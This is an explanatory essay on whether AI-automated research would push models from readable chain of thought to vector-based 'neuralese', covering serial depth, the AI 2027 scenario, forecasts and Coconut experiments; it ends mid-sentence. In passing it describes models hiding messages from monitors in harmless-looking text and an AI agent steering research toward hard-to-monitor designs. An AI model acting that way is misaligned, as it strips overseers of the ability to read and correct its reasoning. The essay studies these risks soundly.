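# Would fully automated AI research move AI systems away from natural language?

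## What the question asks and how language models use text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. The most capable models of 2026 do much of their work on hard problems in writing, often producing thousands of words in English or another human language before they give an answer. This text is called the model's *chain of thought* (CoT), and developers can read it. They want to keep it readable because models that misbehave often state their intention there, where a monitor can catch it, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out.

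Language models do a growing share of the research that produces the next language models, and the companies that build them want to automate more of it. If AI systems did all of that research, would their successors still reason in natural language?

This question has two parts: whether AI systems will move away from natural language at all, and whether automating AI research would be the cause. Human researchers are already working on models that reason without words. If they succeed before AI research is fully automated, the move will have happened without full automation.

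"Natural language" also covers three uses of text. Models reason in it, AI agents (models that act over many steps, using tools) send each other messages in it, and people get their finished work in it. Any of these could change without the others. Outputs look the hardest to change, because an AI has to produce essays, emails and code to be useful to anyone, whatever goes on inside it, as Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) notes. For messages between agents, *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a 2026 technical note from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a swarm of agents that swap unreadable vectors as more worrying than a single agent that thinks in them, since far more computation then happens with no readable text in between. It adds that once a company has models that reason in vectors, getting them to communicate in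 vectors may be very easy. A change in reasoning could therefore soon lead to a change in messages, and most of the technical argument is about reasoning.

### Tokens, layers and training

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of a hundred thousand entries or more. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of *layers*. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. An attention block lets each position in the text draw on vectors from earlier positions. A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one token from that distribution.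 One run through all the layers is called a *forward pass* and produces a single token.

Two kinds of training shape a language model's output. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers when the prediction is off. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a rewarded result. For reasoning models, the reward usually depends on the final answer and not directly on the chain of thought, so training shapes the chain of thought only through how it helps the model get the answer right.

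Readable reasoning therefore comes mostly from pretraining. A model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words roughly as people do, even in its own reasoning, a tendency Korbak and colleagues call a "natural language prior". Reinforcement learning on answers does not in itself reward keeping that habit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, judge that reasoning training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, and warn that a large increase in such training could change this.

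### Why a transformer has to write things down

Habit only partly explains why language models use text. A transformer also has to write out intermediate steps to carry out long reasoning, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones while it computes each token.

Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 94 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). When the model reaches the 500th token of its reasoning, layer 1 takes in the vectors for tokens 1 to 500 and computes a result at position 500. Layer 2 then does the same with layer 1's outputs at positions 1 to 500, and so on up to layer 94. By then the model may have reached a useful intermediate result, such as that a certain equation has no solution.

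Now the model needs to build on that result, but it has run out of layers. Layer 1 at position 501 cannot use what layer 94 produced at position 500, because attention at any layer uses only the output of the layer just below. Only the token that the model samples gets from the top layer back to the bottom. When the model writes "no solution", those tokens enter layer 1 like any others, and the model has another 94 layers to work with. This is the *text bottleneck*, a point where information must pass through readable tokens before computation continues.

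A language model also passes information from one position to later ones without putting it into words. A half-finished result at layer 40 of position 500 stays available to layer 41 and above at every later position. A lot of information moves this way, across thousands of tokens, but each move also goes up a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe unwritten paths through a transformer as going "up" or "right" and never "down", so an unwritten chain of steps in Qwen3 can climb at most 94 layers, however much text it spans.

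The bottleneck is also very narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits, roughly as much as one number in a hidden state, and Arike points out that a hidden state holds thousands of such numbers. Avoiding that loss is the main attraction of feeding vectors back instead of words. But he adds that much of the lost detail may be superfluous, and that a hard cut-off may free the early layers to specialise.

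None of this guarantees that people can understand what the model writes. The architecture forces long reasoning through tokens, but Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle give those tokens private meanings. Readable reasoning therefore depends on both an architecture that makes the model write and training that leads it to use words with their usual meanings. A new architecture could remove the need to write even if the model's English stayed perfect, and heavy reinforcement learning could garble the English without any change to the architecture.

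Some current models already depart from the plain transformer by using *recurrence*, which means feeding a network's output vectors back into it as input. A mild form is common. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) examines one such model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Three of every four layers in this model are of a recurrent type called GatedDeltaNet, which carries a running state from one position to the next. In general, such layers let unwritten chains grow with the length of the text, but Redwood Research finds the effect moderate for this family because a fairly shallow parallel calculation can produce the same result. The running state also stays within its own layer, so it carries nothing from the last layer back to the first.

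### Counting serial depth

*Serial depth* is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another between two text bottlenecks. Work that can be done in parallel does not add to it. For example, attending to 100,000 earlier tokens at once takes a huge amount of computation but adds very little serial depth.

Arike counts the large operations that Qwen3-235B must run one after another to produce a token. Each of its 94 layers has five such operations (three in the attention block and two in the MLP), so the model can take about 470 sequential steps before it must emit a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can chain together about 470,000 steps, with a readable token after every 470.

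Other people count differently, and the numbers come out so far apart that they are easy to misuse. To add up *n* numbers two at a time takes about log₂ *n* rounds, so a matrix multiplication, which Arike counts as one step, is ten or more steps to anyone who looks inside it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do look inside. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, mark the points that people can read (the tokens), and measure the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit that computes the same thing. They also limit the size of the circuit, since otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make any computation look shallow. Redwood Research uses nearly the same definition with a more permissive list of elementary operations, and offers a rule of thumb for ordinary transformers:

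depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17)

Here *d* is the length of a hidden state, *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. Google's Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and room for 32,768 tokens, so the rule gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood Research's operation-by-operation count gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the upper bound for the same model at 4,490. Arike's method would give 130.

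A limit on serial depth is therefore meaningful only with a rule for counting it. Redwood reports that no open chain-of-thought model exceeds 17,000 on its measure. Comparing that figure with a limit of 10,000 "heavy" operations would make it seem that some models have already stopped reasoning in text, but the two numbers are in different units.

### Where neuralese begins

*Latent reasoning* is reasoning that a model does in hidden states instead of written tokens. Every transformer does some of it in every forward pass. *Neuralese*, the stronger form that worries people, is latent reasoning carried through long chains of recurrence that people cannot read directly. For example, if a model fed its final hidden state back into layer 1 a thousand times before writing anything, its serial depth would be a thousand times that of one pass.

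The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a test for whether an AI "primarily uses text" in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, a post that set the terms for a prediction market. The market concerned the first AI able to speed up AI progress thirtyfold, so it already assumed that machines would be doing most of the research. The test has two conditions. First, every path of more than 100,000 serial operations must pass through words or pieces of words that make sense to at least some human readers. Second, the AI must use at least a million serial operations to generate its answer, which excludes systems that never think for long in any medium. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count. The words must be intelligible, but they don't have to be an honest record of the model's reasoning.

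Roger counts four heavy operations per layer, while Arike counts five. Roger's count gives about 400 for a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The difference matters little at this scale. At 470 steps per token, Qwen3 reaches a million operations after about 2,130 tokens, a modest length for a chain of thought today. For comparison, Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to process a signal and fire, a brain performs 100,000 serial steps in 100 seconds and a million in just under 17 minutes.

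Arike adopts the test but lowers the first limit to 10,000. He argues that a model that could run 100,000 heavy operations without writing anything would already be very different from current models, which can run up to about 500. The stricter limit still allows about 21 full passes through Qwen3 without writing anything.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks drawing the line this way is a mistake. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (Arike, 2026) quotes his objection. Irving had been asking specialists in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies what circuits of a given depth can compute, whether limiting depth tells you much about what a system can do. So far they had agreed that the limit has to be very low to tell you much. He calls a depth in the hundreds a "fake bound". Arike takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since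 existing models already exceed a hundred serial operations, and finds the general point plausible.

It is plausible because shallow circuits can be extremely wide. Twenty rounds of pairwise addition are enough to sum a million numbers. Some results point the other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite one showing that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve a standard planning problem in which an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain results. But such theorems describe how the required depth grows as problems get larger. They do not establish whether 470 steps, or 5,000, would be enough to work out how to deceive a monitor on an ordinary working day. Irving's objection seems right as far as safety goes, since a model can stay well inside the limits that Roger and Arike set and still hide something that matters. Those limits are still useful for telling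 when AI has moved to another way of reasoning.

*Categorical taboos are much better than threshold taboos*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using no threshold and calling any recurrence outside natural language neuralese, arguing that nobody has agreed on a threshold and that companies keep their frontier models' layer counts secret. The post also gives the best argument against this rule, which is that a 128-layer model that runs through its layers eight times is, in principle, no harder to monitor than a 1,024-layer model that runs through them once. Depth is the better guide to how much a model can think without writing, but outsiders could tell when a company had broken the categorical rule, if they knew the model's design at all.

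### What full automation means

Full automation of AI research means that AI systems choose, run and interpret the research that produces their successors, with no human doing the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition but adds a condition about authority, defining the handoff as complete once AI agents develop their successors "without any human direction, execution, review, or authorization". If a person must still approve each large training run, the process is not fully automated, even if AI systems can do all the research and the person never rejects a run.

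AI research is only partly automated today, though automation is advancing quickly. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. People still set the broad direction and make the decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. The five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model, also separates its top two levels by who sets the direction. At level four, an AI plans and carries out research towards objectives that people have set, and at level five it also identifies the objectives. The report offers level five as a reference point and does not claim that any system has reached it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) nonetheless think that full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously as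 a possibility.

Handing research decisions to AI matters more for the future of natural language than handing over the labour. People still choose which designs to explore and which large training runs to approve, and those choices determine whether the next model reasons in words or in vectors. Pistillo and colleagues warn that an AI agent that sets a company's research agenda could steer it towards the architectures that are hardest to monitor. The agent could do this without a sinister motive if those architectures scored better. But human researchers under competitive pressure could make the same choice for the same reason. Automation would be the cause only if AI researchers adopted designs that people in their place would have rejected, or found designs that people would not have found until much later.

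## The AI 2027 scenario and later forecasts

The best-known forecast of a switch to neuralese appears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Its writers include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, highly ranked forecaster Eli Lifland, and blogger Scott Alexander. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each generation of its AI to help build the next.

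### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

At the start of 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 designs and carries out experiments almost as well as the best human engineers. It is worse at deciding which experiments are worth doing, a skill AI 2027 calls research taste, where it ranks at the 25th percentile of the company's scientists. Every human researcher manages a team of AI copies, and OpenBrain improves its algorithms about three times as fast as it would without AI.

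In March, with thousands of Agent-2 copies at work, the company makes two breakthroughs. The first is a more efficient training method, in which the company runs a model for a long time or in many copies, keeps the best results, and trains the model to reach them directly. The second is "neuralese recurrence and memory". The new model, Agent-3, feeds vectors from its late layers back into its early ones. It also stores its long-term memory as bundles of vectors in memory banks, whereas earlier agents kept notes in text. Some banks last only for one task, while others serve every agent that works for a given person, company or type of job.

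A shared bank of vectors also lets copies of an AI communicate without words. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares this to telepathy in which people could email each other their mental states. Researchers then can't read these messages to find out what the copies are communicating.

In AI 2027, the models' reasoning becomes harder to follow in two steps. From March, OpenBrain's researchers can no longer read what Agent-3 is thinking. They must ask it for a translation or summary, or study its vectors with *interpretability* tools (methods for working out what a network's internal numbers represent), which are still limited. Agent-4 arrives in September, and its neuralese is as foreign to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. This weakens OpenBrain's main fallback, which is using Agent-3 to test Agent-4. The two models share the same pretraining, and both have recurrence and vector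 memory, but Agent-4 has had much more and better *post-training*, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. AI 2027 therefore predicts that once a model thinks in vectors, further training will make its internal language unreadable even to its predecessor, without another change of architecture.

### The switch comes before full automation

OpenBrain adopts neuralese while people still do an important part of the research. In June, three months after the switch, removing them would slow the work by half. The company doesn't have an AI that can do every intellectual task in AI research as well as the best human until August. People keep their authority even longer. In October, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and in the darker of the story's two endings, the leading AI still needs permission for high-level decisions in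 mid-2028.

Partial automation brings the switch forward in *AI 2027*, but researchers had already come up with the design. AI help makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, twice as fast by the end of that year and three times as fast from January 2027. If progress is smooth, the 14 months before the breakthrough contain 24 to 30 months of human-speed progress, so people working without AI help would have got there roughly a year later. The scenario reproduces a diagram of the design from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta, who had tried it on a small scale.

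In the more hopeful ending, AI research becomes highly automated while the models' reasoning stays readable. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank. Half a million copies of Agent-4 now have to message each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read everything and the safety team can look for lies. The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in English, and does not train that reasoning to look nice. By December 2027, AI systems do all the AI research in both the United States and China, and OpenBrain's models still reason in English. Its staff read the reports and argue about what to do next.

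English survives there because people insist on it and accept slower AI research. The AI Futures Project guesses that Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, and Safer-1 only 20-fold. Alexander treats the choice as pivotal, and hopes that researchers who face it in real life will remember which decision doomed humanity in the story. He also suggests that the technology that makes neuralese possible might produce models that can translate it but are too dumb to plot, which would let monitoring resume.

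In the darker ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Agent-4 designs its successor through research that people cannot follow. The AI Futures Project describes the result, Agent-5, as something between a neural network and a traditional computer program, with much of the network rewritten in code that is readable but very long and arcane. A global memory bank links its 400,000 copies. So even where AI systems have the most freedom, the writers imagine a mixture of vectors for communication and something closer to a formal language inside the model.

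### Why the writers chose April 2027

When AI 2027 came out, no leading company was known to have put neuralese into its frontier models. AI 2027 guesses that the performance gain was too small to justify slower training. An ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens in an existing text at once, but a model that feeds its vectors back into itself has to process them one after another. This mostly slows pretraining and any later training on text written in advance. Reinforcement learning is affected less because the model has to generate its answers token by token anyway, but in early 2025 post-training was still a small part of total training.

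*AI 2027* forecast that by April 2027 the trade-off would look "much better" for neuralese, because techniques would improve and post-training would take up a larger share of training. The second change was under way within months. Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that companies had until recently used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training, while the announcement of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, seemed to imply roughly equal amounts. Companies run by people made that shift, so if it is the deciding factor, the switch to neuralese doesn't require automated AI researchers.

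The forecast is also less definite than the story built on it. It covers how attractive neuralese will look, but gives no probability that any company will adopt it, and the writers consider other outcomes possible. Companies might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to interpret. Or they might train English reasoning to look nice, so that models learn to pass each other hidden messages in text that seems harmless to a monitor. The writers think either would work much like neuralese in their story. But they say the AIs that first automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

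The scenario's writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive, but they did not think it more likely than not to arrive by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the writers' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) ranged from 2028 to 2035.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push it later. Applying the same 65% to the two years between April 2025 and the scenario's neuralese date of April 2027 moves that date to about May 2028. This conversion is rough because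 the grading covered measures such as benchmark scores, and a change of architecture could come early or late regardless of them.

No title on the AI Futures Project's list of posts up to October 2026 announces a revised date for neuralese. Kokotajlo is still worried about it. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Kokotajlo responded with expletives when news broke in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra model runs its layers more than once per token. Hashim thinks Astra would hardly count as neuralese, because OpenAI puts the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

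### Dates and odds from other forecasters

Several other forecasts are specific enough to compare. In June 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released*. Roger's test for whether an AI "primarily uses text" became a market on Manifold, where people bet play money, titled *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* Alexander's commentary inspired another Manifold market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*. The programmer Taylor Lunt made a personal prediction in his rebuttal of the scenario, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025).

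| Forecast | Date of figure | What has to happen | Forecasters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Someone releases a model "using neuralese recurrence" to the public | 13 | Median 19 June 2027; middle half from September 2026 to September 2028; 10.2% after 1 January 2030 |
| Manifold, Roger's market | December 2025 | The first AI that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold primarily uses text | 10 | 47% |
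| Manifold, 2030 market | February 2026 | A state-of-the-art model with millions of users thinks in neuralese by the end of 2030 | 22 | 70% |
| Lunt | 2025 | Language models still use text-based chain of thought at the end of 2027 | 1 | Yes |

None of these groups is large. According to Manifold, Roger's market had nine traders and stood at 56% in May 2025, so a single confident trader could have caused the fall to 47%.

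The wording of the questions makes these forecasts harder to interpret than the number of forecasters does. Metaculus forecasters gave about a 90% chance of neuralese by the start of 2030, while Manifold traders gave 70% by the end of that year. But the Metaculus headline sets no minimum for size or quality, so a modest model could settle it, whereas the Manifold question requires a leading model with millions of users. The Manifold question is much looser in another respect. Its creator is guided by whether people can follow the AI's thinking and has said that a mixture of text, images and video would probably count.

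The Metaculus question also requires public release, so a neuralese model that a company kept private would not settle it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-3 privately from March 2027 and releases only a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, to the public in July. Someone who believed the scenario exactly, and assumed that the smaller model kept the same design, would therefore have answered July 2027, very close to the median forecast.

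Roger's market has no fixed deadline for neuralese, because it is settled when the thirtyfold speed-up comes. A trader who was sure that neuralese would eventually win could still bet on text if they expected the speed-up first. In *AI 2027*, the switch to neuralese comes first, and the speed-up passes 30 about five months later, between August and September 2027. The scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, however, while Roger's covers AI progress as a whole. Of all these forecasts, Roger's bears most directly on automated research, but it concerns only the AI that does the research, not what that AI would go on to build.

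If a company released a model that ran through its 94 layers 50 times before each token but otherwise wrote clear English, the model would do 23,500 heavy operations in a row between tokens, assuming five per layer. That is well within Roger's limit of 100,000, so by his definition the model would still primarily use text. It exceeds Arike's limit of 10,000, so he would call it neuralese. Metaculus might well count it as neuralese recurrence. The answer on the 2030 market would depend on whether people could still follow the model's thinking.

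An ordinary transformer whose written reasoning had drifted into a dialect that nobody can read would count differently under these forecasts. It would not settle the Metaculus question, because it has no recurrence, and Arike explicitly excludes such drift from his definition. But it would fail Roger's test, which requires intelligible words, and the 2030 market should resolve to yes under its creator's principle. Lunt could argue that he was right, since the model would still reason in text.

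Settling these questions also requires knowing how a model works, which is difficult when companies keep their designs secret. Roger has said he will rely on speculation about AI architectures for a companion question, Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test*.

### Lunt's case for text lasting through 2027

Lunt expects AI systems to keep using text because he expects progress in language models to stall. He thinks these models are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, and bad at the "deep" thinking that produces new ideas, partly because they lack recurrence. He compares a language model to a person who gets ten seconds to think, writes down one word, and forgets everything else before starting again. The comparison overstates the problem, since a transformer can still use hidden states from earlier positions when it processes later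 ones.

Lunt thinks feeding vectors back into the model would help, but would still lose information unless the vectors were about as large as the model's whole internal state. He would prefer a model with a persistent state, but doubts one will come soon, because recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run.

Lunt's broader pessimism has not held up well. He predicted that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027, and estimated the gain to his own work at less than 25%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median estimate, as of August 2026, that AI doubled the speed of coding. It also cites an internal Anthropic survey from that April in which the average gain was fourfold. These gains undermine Lunt's reason for expecting text to last. But his prediction about chain of thought could still come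 true, because the gains came from models that do their long reasoning in text, and companies have therefore had less need to abandon it.

### Arike's undecided verdict

Arike collected six arguments for a transition to neuralese and seven against. The most general argument in favour is that neuralese must win in the limit, since a model that can think in vectors can still write things down whenever that works better. Arike also considers an analogy with human thought, but gives it little weight. Albert Einstein said that words did not seem to play any role in his thought, and one study found no correlation between impaired inner speech and attention or executive function, though it had only 11 patients.

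Several of the arguments against a move away from natural language concern practical limits on training. Text written by people and models spells out reasoning in words, but developers have no comparable store of reasoning in vectors for pretraining a new kind of model. Researchers have also known for about 30 years that recurrence tends to make training unstable. A deeper forward pass takes longer, and because companies rarely train a model for more than six months, a deeper model gets through fewer examples. Larger batches can offset this only up to a point.

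A commenter on the post added that a model can reread its written reasoning, find the step where it went wrong, insert a correction and train on the improved version. This ability would give AI researchers a reason to keep text even if no person read it. Arike accepted the argument but replied that neuralese models might eventually learn to examine their own reasoning too, though this could be much harder than rereading text.

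After going through all thirteen, Arike wrote that he was "not much closer to having a confident opinion" on whether neuralese would win. He was slightly more optimistic about sticking to transformers than two markets he looked at implied. Roger's was at 47%, and Leo Gao's was at 91% on transformers still being the leading design for language models by 2026. These percentages measure different things. A transformer altered to reason in vectors is still a transformer, so Gao's market could resolve to yes even if models had already stopped reasoning in text.

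Arike's indecision is reasonable, but his arguments for and against neuralese conflict less than they seem to. Those in favour are mostly about what it could do after enough research, while many of those against are about its current drawbacks. Research tends to reduce such drawbacks, so together the arguments are better evidence that neuralese will be adopted later than that it never will be. Better engineering would not, however, remove the value that customers and safety teams place on readable reasoning.

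In September 2026, Arike concluded in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* that Astra had probably not left the current paradigm. He also asked why OpenAI had turned to recurrence when it did, and suggested that enough computing power may now go into reinforcement learning to make recurrent models worthwhile. *AI 2027* had predicted that much the same condition would make recurrence worthwhile by April 2027.

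## Coconut: reasoning with vectors fed back into the model

The diagram that *AI 2027* reproduces comes from Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to reason in vectors instead of words. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Other researchers have since shown which parts of the method worked.

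The change to the model is small. An ordinary model uses its last hidden state at position *t*, written *h*ₜ, to draw a token. At the next position it takes in that token's embedding, which is the vector that stands for the token. Coconut skips the draw:

Ordinary model: next input = *e*(*x*ₜ₊₁), the embedding of the token drawn using *h*ₜ

Coconut: next input = *h*ₜ

A special marker after the question switches the model into this mode, and another switches it back to writing. Hao and colleagues tried letting the model choose when to stop, but a fixed number of vectors worked about as well, so they used that.

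With six vectors, GPT-2 runs through its 12 layers seven times before it writes anything. That is 84 layers in a row, or 420 heavy operations, counting five per layer as Arike does. A single forward pass of Qwen3-235B has 470. The model in the best-known neuralese experiment therefore did less unwritten serial reasoning than a large ordinary model does for every token, although the design allows a much longer loop.

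### Removing the written steps one at a time

Nobody had examples of good reasoning in vectors to train on, so the Meta team started with written solutions and gradually removed the steps. If a problem has two written steps, "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 − 2 = 10", the model first learns to write both and the answer. In the next stage, vectors replace the first step, and the model learns to write "12 − 2 = 10" and the answer. Then vectors replace both steps, and the model writes only the answer. The training algorithm scores only the text that comes after the vectors, so it trains them to be useful for what follows, not to encode the steps they replaced.

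The team used three sets of questions. GSM8k consists of school maths problems, and ProntoQA of simple logical deductions. The team created the third, ProsQA, to require planning. For example, the model has to decide whether Rex the dax is a blicket or a gorple, given rules about which made-up creatures belong to which groups. Many of the rules lead to neither answer, so the model has to search for a chain that reaches one of them.

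| How the team trained GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

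Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA but lost to it by almost 9 on GSM8k. Its reasoning was much shorter. On ProntoQA, it used 9 positions per question, including the vectors, while written reasoning used more than 92.

Coconut beat written reasoning on ProsQA, but the lower rows of the table show that its vectors hardly mattered there. A model that went through the same training stages without any vectors scored 95.5%, so nearly all of the improvement came from gradually removing the written steps. The vectors did matter on GSM8k, although Coconut did worse than written reasoning on that benchmark. They beat blank tokens by ten points. Blank tokens also give the model extra positions to compute in, but they don't feed the last layer's output back into the first.

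Adding vectors does not always narrow the gap on maths. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they went from zero to one to two vectors per written step. But in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a Coconut model scored 32.65% with both 6 and 21 vectors, while its speed advantage shrank from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. This is a serious weakness in a replacement for chain of thought, which became so valuable because models could write more of it on harder problems.

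CODI, a successor to Coconut, gives the vectors more guidance. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as training a model that reasons in vectors to match, at chosen points in the solution, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. CODI therefore depends on written reasoning even more directly than Coconut does.

### Several search paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for the ProsQA result. They thought a vector might keep several paths open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. To test this, they made the model switch to words after each vector. In one example, the model had to choose among four groups that a character called Alex belonged to. After one vector, it gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. A model that had committed to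 lempus could not have switched to rorpus, so it seemed to be exploring the branches in parallel, as in a breadth-first search.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a transformer can work this way. The task is to find which of two places on a map of one-way roads can be reached from a starting point. The first vector mixes the embeddings of all the places one road away, the next adds those two roads away, and so on. If no place is more than *D* roads from another, *D* vectors are enough, even for a two-layer model. The best method known for a shallow transformer that writes its steps needs a number of steps that grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of places. For 100 places no more than six roads apart, that means six vectors compared with on the order of 10,000 written steps.

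That comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs *n*² steps, and Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear whether fewer would be enough. Their proof also assumes that the embeddings of all tokens are at right angles to each other, so that a mixture of them can be separated again. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. A model for a puzzle with 40 symbols can easily meet that condition, but a language model with 100,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions cannot.

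A vector that could hold several paths might still not do so after real training. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that it will in a simplified two-layer model, because training never weights one path so heavily that the model drops the others. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested larger models by deleting the vectors when the model answered. GPT-2 trained with Coconut scored 99.0% on ProsQA both with and without its vectors. Across four models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the largest drop was one point. The model already ranked its final answer highest at the first vector, which suggests that it solved the puzzle in a single pass and then kept that answer through the remaining vectors.

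Small models that had never learned ordinary language behaved very differently. A two-layer model trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA scored 94.5% with its vectors and 13.8% without them, and the vectors gave weight to several possible next steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that predicting text teaches a model to settle on one word in its last layers, discarding the alternatives. They saw this tendency grow during the pretraining of a billion-parameter model. But this can't be the full explanation, because small models that first learned to solve the puzzle in writing still gave weight to several options afterwards.

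In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and swapped the reasoning between questions. When Llama 3 8B received written reasoning from another question, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With another question's vectors, its accuracy hardly changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. However, the team had trained the models to use vectors on ProntoQA, and general knowledge questions may require little of that skill. The experiment shows that Coconut training doesn't automatically make a larger model rely on its vectors, but it is weaker evidence about what better training could achieve.

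On this evidence, small models built to search in parallel using vectors do so, but models converted from reasoning in text mostly don't. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, Hao suspects that Coconut would have done better at maths if it had reasoned in vectors from the start of its training. Testing that would mean using this kind of recurrence in pretraining, the stage where it needs the most compute.

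### Why a wider channel may not help

The usual argument for accepting that drawback is that text is a very narrow bottleneck. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, holds 64,000 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6. Each time a model writes a token, it seems to discard more than 99.9% of the information in its hidden state.

Coconut's results show that a higher ratio need not mean more correct answers. Each GPT-2 hidden state has 768 numbers, so six of them hold 73,728 bits at 16 bits per number. The model's written solutions to GSM8k problems averaged 25 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, or at most 390 bits. The vectors had almost 190 times the capacity, but the model got fewer answers right with them than with written solutions.

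One reason is that a hidden state contains no new facts about the problem. The model computed it from text that it can still see, so in principle it could compute the same thing again. Feeding the state back saves computation and, above all, layers, which can help a lot. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment on questions with two linked parts, where a model sometimes failed because it solved the first part in too late a layer to have layers left for the second. Copying that late result back into an earlier layer fixed up to 66% of those failures.

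A model also usually loses little by discarding the alternatives when it picks a word. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of next-token predictions in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The average was 0.18 nats, or about a quarter of a bit, so most of the time the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. Where the probability was more spread out, the choice was often between prepositions or punctuation marks, and keeping both options open there would not help the model explore another line of reasoning.

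Choosing a word can even help, because it wipes out small errors. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* raised this possibility, and Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, worked it out mathematically. If slight noise in a hidden state isn't enough to change which token comes out on top, the next step starts from exactly the same embedding as it would have without the noise. A vector passes the noise on. In their model, the expected squared error after *M* steps is

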